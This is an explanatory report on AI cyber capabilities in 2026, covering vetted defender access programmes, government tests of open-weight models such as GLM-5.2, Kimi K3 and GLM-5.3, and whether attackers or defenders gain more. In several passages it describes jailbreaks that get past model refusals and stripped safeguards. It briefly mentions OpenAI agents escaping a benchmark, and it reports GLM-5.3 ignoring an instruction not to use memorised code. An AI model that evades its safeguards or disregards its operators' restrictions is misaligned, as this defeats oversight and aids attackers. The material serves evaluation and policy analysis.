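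A government could choose either policy without the other. In July 2026, closed models in the United States had strict refusals and open models faced few limits, which left Hugging Face relying on a model made abroad. A government that relaxed refusals on closed models and restricted open ones would give defenders stronger help from closed models, but no new models they could run privately or keep if a developer withdrew its service.

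Hugging Face's experience supports a case against restricting open models only if closed developers will keep failing some defenders even after improving their filters and vetting. This is plausible, because a single order can cut defenders off, as Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June showed, and no filter is likely to judge every request correctly. Opponents of restrictions also have to show that defenders gain more from open releases than attackers do. The incident can't support that comparison, because no attacker in it used an open-weight model.

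### How OpenAI admits defenders

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. The company later expanded it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, OpenAI has since divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier that also allows authorised attacks, in which security staff try to break into systems they have permission to test.

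An individual who wants Blue access must have a paid account, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. The key makes it harder for a criminal to take over a vetted account. In an organisation, an administrator must apply, and OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and planned work. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers whether applicants can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which probably favours well-known firms and researchers.

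Blue access reduces refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation also has Red access. Individuals can't apply for Red. Blue members also have to switch the reduced refusals on, so a responder who forgets to do so in an emergency will still face the standard safeguards.

Anthropic reorganised its vetting in October 2026. Its Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers, which all include its strongest models but have different safeguards.

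| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | Code review, patching, planning for threats | Code review, patching, finding flaws in one's own source code, sorting alerts |
| Defensive tier | Blue: incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws |
| Tier for authorised attacks | Red: break-in tests and exploit writing, for approved organisations | Red Team Access: break-in tests and imitation of real attackers |
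| Most restricted access | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval inside Red | Specialized Access, which Project Glasswing's members join |
| Newest models in the defensive tier | Standard safeguards | Reduced safeguards |

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* says independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply for Defense Access. So on paper, either company's entry tier would now cover the work Hugging Face needed done.

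### What Project Glasswing has achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it initially gave the model to a group of large companies and foundations so that they could repair important software before other developers released similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 further organisations. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use.

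Anthropic added about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing in June. It chose them largely for their reach, and each also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic reported on 22 May that its roughly 50 early partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as in an earlier version it had checked with an older Claude model. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws and rated 400 of them high or critical.

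Outsiders cannot check most of this total, because Anthropic and its partners withhold details of unfixed flaws. A separate Anthropic scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects provides better evidence. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of them and confirmed that 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

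Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thinks it missed some unannounced fixes. But it concedes that the number is also low because maintainers were overloaded. Some asked it to send reports more slowly.

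In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. His complaint about patches applies more to the open-source scan than to the partners, who can fix their own code without waiting for volunteers, as Mozilla did.

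By July the count had passed 100,000 flaws of all kinds, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*. But Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing's partners had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", and it began offering free scans to open-source projects.

These results support giving defenders strong models before attackers have them. They are less relevant to emergencies, because they mostly consist of flaws that people found in their own software with no intruder present. Anthropic does describe one live case, in which the model helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. An open-weight release could not provide the same head start, since attackers would get the model on the same day.

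### Small organisations and urgent incidents

The main objection to vetted access is that it leaves out the defenders who most need help. Delangue wrote that "all defenders (not just a few selected ones)" need powerful models. Anthropic's own estimate supports him. The company said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, no more than about 0.1% of that number. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place.

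Access has widened since then. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the model was available in Claude Security, the company's code-scanning product, and that partners would soon build it into their own defence tools. Those tools could matter most to small companies, many of which buy their security from a supplier and would never apply to an AI developer themselves. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the US public sector, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

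Some users have still had no way to apply. In *Cyber blocks*, a discussion on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a customer who used Claude through Cursor complained of repeated refusals. On its form, Anthropic told the customer to apply through Cursor, which had no application process. Cursor's staff replied that they were working on one and that business customers would get it first.

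Even when a large model's weights are open, a small company may lack the machines to run it. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a business with modest hardware could manage with Qwen 3.6 27B, a much smaller open-weight model. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2. If that reader's estimate is right, many medium-sized firms could afford the hardware, though perhaps a local charity or school could not.

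It is harder to judge whether approval would come quickly enough in an emergency. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved about three hours later. That delay would have mattered little to Hugging Face, which was trying to save days. But the researcher had published work and a clear link to an organisation, and AppSec Santa suspects that Anthropic looks for such a record. An unknown administrator who applies on a Saturday night might wait much longer.

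Defenders can avoid the wait by applying for vetted access before an incident, as OpenAI urged them to do after the attack. Hugging Face's advice to prepare a local model also requires planning ahead. A company that has done neither can still download an open model at any hour, but a vetting team may not be available when the company needs it.

Advance approval also doesn't guarantee confidentiality. Daybreak members do not automatically get OpenAI's option to have their data deleted immediately, so a company that wants to submit stolen passwords or customer records has to arrange that separately. Some companies may use vetted access for the hardest analysis and a local model for evidence they can't send out. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face to its programme, so Hugging Face now has both options.

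## How government testers rated GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 helped investigate an attack, but its value to attackers depends on how well it can carry one out. Government testers in the United States and Britain published three studies of open-weight models' ability to do this in July 2026. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, the day before the first recorded action against Hugging Face, and released it on 17 July. AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* the same day. It estimates the capability lag, the number of months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. On 23 July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported jointly on Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

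### Turning known flaws into exploits

CAISI's main test of hacking ability was ExploitBench, which is separate from ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running when its agents escaped. Lee and Brumley (2026) built ExploitBench from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each flaw.

The model receives the vulnerable code and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. It has up to 300 turns to build an attack, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley score 16 separate achievements. The easiest is running the flawed code. The model then has to make the program misbehave, usually by crashing it, and after that read and change memory inside the "sandbox" that V8 uses to contain attacks. The hardest are reaching memory outside the sandbox and, finally,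 running code of the attacker's choice, which gives full control of the target. Automatic checks confirm each achievement. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the checker puts a random number there and requires the exploit to return it, so a model can't pass by claiming success.

CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult "capture the flag" problems, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The scores below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

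| Score (per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: share of achievements reached | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: share of problems solved | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

CAISI drew on these scores when it rated GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In general ability, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so it was closer to the best closed models in hacking than in other work.

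The scoring gives easy achievements the same weight as hard ones, and a model can collect several without producing anything an attacker could use. GLM-5.2's score of 21.4 per cent therefore doesn't mean that it completed a fifth of the exploits. In the later joint assessment, GLM-5.2 didn't gain full control in any of the 41 cases.

### Why GLM-5.2 has two ExploitBench scores

GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, though The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports 24.4. Neither institute explained why the score rose from 21.4. The increase is more than three times the standard error CAISI gave for the lower figure, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

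The software around the model is one possible cause. For its July report, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in its own testing system and switched on automatic "nudges", such as a reminder to submit something before the model runs out of turns. Lee and Brumley found that nudges can change results a lot. With nudges, GPT-5.5 gained some control of memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. The result for GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2's predecessor, hardly changed.

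Another possible cause is how testers combine repeated attempts. Lee and Brumley credit a model with everything it achieved across three attempts. The public leaderboard, as Anthropic describes it, also gives an average over all attempts, which can't be higher than the combined score. Z.ai's launch figures for GLM-5.3, reported by KrASIA, also put GLM-5.2 at 24.4, so the higher number may come from a shared source such as that leaderboard.

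Scores from different reports are therefore a poor basis for comparison. Kimi K3's 32 per cent in the joint assessment can be compared with GLM-5.2's 24 per cent in the same assessment, but not with Mythos Preview's 57 per cent in the earlier report.

### CAISI's scale

CAISI also combines several benchmarks into one score for each model. Its method assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty, and it chooses the levels that best fit the record of successes and failures. On the published scale, this amounts to

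chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1, so it succeeds in ten of every eleven attempts, or about 91 per cent. Another 400 points would make the odds 100 to 1 but raise the success rate only to 99 per cent. The Decoder describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the *probability* of solving a task, which is impossible for a task that a model already solves half the time.

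The CTF-Archive scores help show how big a difference one point represents. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 per cent, which gives it odds of about 0.65 to 1 of solving a problem, and Mythos Preview scored 65.6 per cent, or about 1.9 to 1. If all the problems were equally hard, that threefold difference in odds would equal roughly 190 points.

A single score doesn't show whether a model is better at some kinds of hacking than others. This matters most for Kimi K3, because the testers had to estimate its score from ExploitBench alone, and the margin of error is wider than for other models.

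### Which requests the models refused

CAISI wrote 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, on subjects such as sabotage and evading security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which often made the answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where nothing in the request suggests a crime.

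An attacker may therefore get help just by leaving out the purpose of a request. The same leniency let Hugging Face analyse the intruder's code. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place for these tests and treats the results as a lower bound, because anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals.

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint tests either. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, occasionally refused AISI's requests, mainly when asked to work out how compiled software functions. AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

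### The simulated company network

An exploit is only one part of a break-in, so both institutes tested whether models can carry out a whole attack. They used "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attackers) with about 20 machines in four separate sections. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, which include exploring the network, stealing login details and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with some access to the network and may process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

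| Joint assessment of July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

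With only one success in ten attempts, the model's true success rate could be less than 1 per cent or more than 40. But an attacker can try again. If the true rate were 10 per cent and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI put the cost of a full-length run with GLM-5.2 at about $46, so if Kimi K3's prices are similar, cost would do little to deter an attacker. On a real network, though, early failures might alert the victim.

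TechInformed points out that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 on average also doesn't put Kimi K3 halfway to the goal.

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the top US models in the comparison are unnamed. So readers can't tell how many of them an ordinary customer could use at the time.

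The Decoder suggests why Kimi K3 scored poorly on hacking but well on general tests. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, the filters on closed models also slow their open competitors. But the joint tests didn't examine how Moonshot trained the model, and a broad lack of hacking experience could produce the same scores.

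### Measuring the lag in months

AISI measures how far a new open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well and counting the time between their releases. In July it used two kinds of test and got a different lag from each.

AISI tested narrow skills with 70 short tasks at four difficulty levels, ranging from tasks a technically trained novice could solve to tasks that need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels. Import AI (2026) puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 at 4.3 months.

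On The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

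Private tests suggest that GLM-5.2 was particularly weak at long attacks. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), it showed about as much technical depth on short tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, on which both of those models did better. It often completed the early stages and then failed to build on them. Its lag may be even smaller in defensive work. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), evaluations by the companies Graphistry and Semgrep rated it on a par with leading American models at investigation and bug-finding.

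AISI's figure of four to seven months is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Those earlier tests were internal, so outsiders can't check them in the same detail.

A shorter lag in months may not mean a smaller gap in ability, because closed models were also improving faster. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish with 80 per cent reliability. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. A lag of six to ten months is about 0.8 to 1.3 doublings at the slower pace, and the shorter lag of four to seven months is about 0.9 to 1.5 at the faster pace. By this rough calculation, the gap in ability had not narrowed.

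### What the tests leave out

AISI's ranges in July had no defenders watching the network and no defensive software, and they did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure there was a route to the goal. A good score therefore shows what a model could do to a vulnerable, undefended network, but is much weaker evidence of what it could do to a well-run one.

Both institutes switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards (the filters and monitoring that a host runs around a model) to measure the most those models could do. Someone with an ordinary paid account faces those safeguards, so an open-weight model several months behind may be a more useful hacking tool for them than a stronger model that blocks the request. The measured lag applies better to an attacker who can get past the filters, or to a vetted defender who doesn't face them.

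The tests probably understate what open-weight models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them, so it thinks its results are slightly low. CAISI didn't test GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed, although this matters little for exploit-building, where the model never refused. More computing would also help some models. AISI found in spring that scores on its ranges were still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

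Another reason Kimi K3's results were preliminary is that the institutes tested it before Moonshot had published the weights, and they could run only some of their tests because of how the company hosted it.

### Estimates since July

AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. An open-weight model came close within five months of that jump. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but they acknowledged that defenders could benefit from GLM-5.3.

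In October, the research group Epoch AI published a longer estimate of the lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an index that combines several hacking benchmarks.

On 8 December, AISI reported that the gap had "broadly held" (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new ranges, the model did about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June. These ranges partly address the complaint about undefended networks. One of them, Doing Life, has real-time antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude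 Mythos 5*, 2026), a difference too small to be meaningful with so few attempts. Neither model completed the hardest range.

The lag looks shorter in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, so a defender who had to switch from the Chinese model to the American one would lose almost three months of progress.

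| Estimate | Open-weight model | Kind of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | About 4 months to release, 5 to published weights |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

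### What a few months are worth to defenders

AISI calls the lag "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Suppose a security team needs a month to find and confirm a flaw with a new closed model, and the software's maintainers then take the customary 90 days to fix it. If open-weight models catch up in four months, the low end of AISI's estimate, the fix arrives at about the same time and users have had no time to install it. If they catch up in seven months, the high end, users have about three months to install it.

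The calculation assumes that attackers don't learn of the flaw earlier, but they can learn of it from the fix, because software projects often publish corrected code before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to produce working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. ExploitBench sets much the same task, since it gives the model the patch. Once an open-weight model can do this reliably, the lag between open and closed models no longer protects users of newly fixed software, and their safety depends on how quickly they receive the update.

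The lag also does little to protect organisations that neglect basic security. Kimi K3's one complete run in July was against a network like those of many small companies, with known weaknesses and nobody monitoring it. Ordinary security work would help such companies, and AISI repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic protections and in defences that use AI.

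Even well-run organisations may lack the staff to use the time. By late October, after a run of serious flaws in widely used software, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cited reports that incident responders were under strain. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs, but he expected the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time.

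## GLM-5.3 and the release of stronger hacking ability

On 14 August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.AI announced its successor, GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which had written a risk framework with Z.AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

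In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Z.AI intended some of this ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole improvement came from further training. Testing a model before release can therefore miss abilities that later training adds. CAISI's July assessment measured what GLM-5.2 could do as released, and a month later Z.AI had turned the same base model into a much stronger hacking tool. Few attackers have Z.AI's resources, but a well-funded group that downloaded GLM-5.2 could try similar training.

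### What happened during the two weeks

Z.AI said that selected security partners would evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings while the company strengthened the safeguards. According to KrASIA, Z.AI limited the most sensitive hacking functions to these partners and to users it had verified. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names only Chinese outside testers, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security firms Qi An Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab.

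Ordinary customers could use the model during the delay too. Before the weights came out, it was available through Z.AI's API, its coding subscription and its coding tool, ZCode, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, had already become popular under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Z.AI did not confirm what Ox Alpha was until the week it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. The partners' advantage was therefore that they faced fewer restrictions.

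On the day of the announcement, Z.AI also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, ChinaTechNews, 2026, reposted from WIRED). Axios describes what seems to be the same programme as an offer to scan open-source maintainers' public code with a GLM model. Z.AI wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", presenting the launch as a benefit to defenders.

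Z.AI runs OpenVuln itself, as a company does with a closed model, and can see who requests which scans. Volunteer maintainers can use it without their own hardware or any skill in running models. But Z.AI learns of each flaw at least as early as the maintainer does, so maintainers have to trust the company with the results. An attacker could also submit a public project they don't maintain, so the service favours defenders only if Z.AI checks that whoever requests a scan is responsible for the code.

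### When the weights came out, and on what terms

*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on 27 August and of the full model on 28 August. Flash has the MIT licence, a short standard licence with almost no conditions. The full model's licence is similar and lets users modify and sell the model. But if a company sells access to hosted models and its group takes in more than $10 billion in twelve months, it must pass a security review before any commercial use. Z.AI conducts the review and decides what it covers.

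That condition affects the largest cloud companies, which are among the hosts best equipped to watch for misuse, while an attacker who runs the model on private machines faces no review. The requirement might improve the companies' safeguards, but it also gives Z.AI a say over the rivals most able to undercut its hosted service.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle than the licence. The full model has 753 billion parameters and takes up about 1,500 gigabytes. Outside developers have compressed it to as little as 217 gigabytes, with a clear loss of quality. Cornelißen calculates that an Apple desktop costing a little over €10,000 could barely hold a moderately compressed copy of 467 gigabytes.

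He argues that anyone who can afford such a machine could also have paid $20 for a commercial model, so the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggested. But he also points out that no provider can cut off a model that people run themselves. For someone planning a crime, that may matter more than the money saved by not buying the hardware.

### Four sets of results

Z.AI, CAISI, Anthropic and the security firm Irregular have each published results for GLM-5.3, and each has some stake in them. Anthropic's results are in the analysis by Fasano and colleagues, and Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the underlying counts. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes Irregular's tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports CAISI's estimate of the lag.

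| Tester | Design | Main results | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, 14 August | Three hacking benchmarks, with GLM-5.3's tests run by Z.AI | 84.5% on CyberGym, 54.4% on ExploitBench | Sells the model |
| CAISI, 17 September | Government assessment of hacking ability | Most capable open-weight model so far at hacking; about four months behind leading US models | Belongs to a government that competes with China |
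| Anthropic, 29 September | 410 attempts to build exploits; simulated attacks on the safeguards | 50 exploits, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview; safeguards bypassed 64% to 100% of the time | Sells competing closed models |
| Irregular, reported 30 October | 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | Three completed at least once; no refusals | Sells security testing to AI developers |

CAISI has no product to sell, but a finding that a Chinese model is dangerous would be useful to officials who want to regulate open models. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration seemed to be considering how to do so. When Z.AI warns that its model is dangerously good at hacking, it also advertises the model.

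### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Z.AI's most quoted figure is GLM-5.3's score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym. In this benchmark, the model receives the source code of an open-source program and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. GLM-5.3 scored 0.7 points higher than the nearest closed model, but Z.AI ran the 1,507 tasks only once, which leaves a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the result is a tie with the best closed models.

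The score also doesn't show how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws that nobody has described. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) makes this point and cites the CyberGym paper, in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws. Security teams that scan their own code with such a model need time to check the results.

| Figures in Z.AI's model card | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
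|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The Fable 5 column probably shows what Mythos 5, the version without Fable's filters, can do. Mythos 5 has the same ExploitBench score, according to news.baeke.info (2026).

GLM-5.3 improved far more at exploiting flaws than at triggering known ones. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled, and it solved over three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.AI reported the jump first, but its size is credible because the institute is a government body that does not sell AI models.

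Anthropic's comparison supports the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12 per cent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 per cent, a difference of six successes in 410 that could easily be chance. Anthropic gains if people see a free competitor as dangerous. But the result was also awkward for a seller of closed models to publish, because it meant admitting that a model anyone can download roughly matches one Anthropic had thought too risky to sell. The four-month lag CAISI reported fits this result, because Mythos Preview appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3 was announced.

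These tests mostly concern single flaws, while Irregular's scenarios are based on actual incidents and are closer to a real break-in. The model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, and it wrote and repaired its own scripts as it went. It completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though this doesn't show how reliably it can repeat them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and slightly different assessment. Irregular first saw progress like GLM-5.3's in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which suggests that open models are further behind on long attacks than CAISI's overall estimate implies.

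Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code. A model can use that memory to spot a planted change without identifying why it is dangerous. Closed models do this too. Any benchmark built from public code may therefore overstate what a model would find in a company's private software.

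In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. A security team that gives GLM-5.3 access to its systems can't assume the model will follow written restrictions.

### What the extra safeguards achieved

Z.AI told Reuters that it had added screening for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. When Z.AI announced the delay, it acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication.

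GLM-5.3's trained refusals were weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular reports no refusals, even though it set openly offensive hacking tasks and used Z.AI's published weights without modification.

Anthropic's comparison shows that GLM-5.3 will usually help an attacker with little skill, while a commercial Claude model usually won't. It is weaker evidence about determined attackers, because someone reportedly jailbroke Claude Fable 5's hacking safeguards in June. It also can't show that Anthropic is better at training models to refuse, because hosted Claude models have filters around them in addition to that training.

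Stronger refusals would have delayed attackers only briefly, because users who run the weights themselves can get around them, a point CAISI made in July. By the end of September, copies of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed were circulating online, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026), in a machine-written summary of a report in The Decoder. If Z.AI used most of the two weeks to improve refusals, it was working on the protection that attackers could most easily undo.

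### Did attackers or defenders gain more?

Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious users. Closed developers had kept that ability behind filters and vetting since April, but now anyone with enough hardware could use it. It may also be cheap to use. Le Fil IA reports that Flash, the smaller model, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.AI's prices.

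Defenders also benefit from the low prices. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web hosting company Vercel, said that his engineers had tested GLM-5.3's ability to find bugs in websites, and that he expected it to be "a boon for defensive security work". Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused that same week to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. A company with suitable machines could now run a strong model for such work without a provider blocking the request.

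Z.AI's benchmark figures support the more worried reading. GLM-5.3 improved much more at building exploits, which attackers need, than at finding flaws, which is mainly what defenders need. Defenders also build exploits, though, to confirm that a flaw is real and decide which to fix first, and GLM-5.2 already scored so well on CyberGym that there was less room to improve. But defenders who could pass a developer's vetting already had stronger closed models for both jobs. GLM-5.3 was a much larger step up for attackers who couldn't get past those models' filters. Until then they had only GLM-5.2 and its rivals, and GLM-5.2 had never gained full control in the 41 ExploitBench cases that CAISI and AISI used.

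Most defenders lack vetted access, and they gained the most, but they may not be able to use what they gained. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published before GLM-5.3, Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI disputed Delangue's view that open tools which stop one attack can then stop millions. He argued that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. OpenVuln might narrow that difference if the maintainers of the hospital's software use it and have time to make repairs, but the hospital would still have to install them.

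### Evidence of use since August

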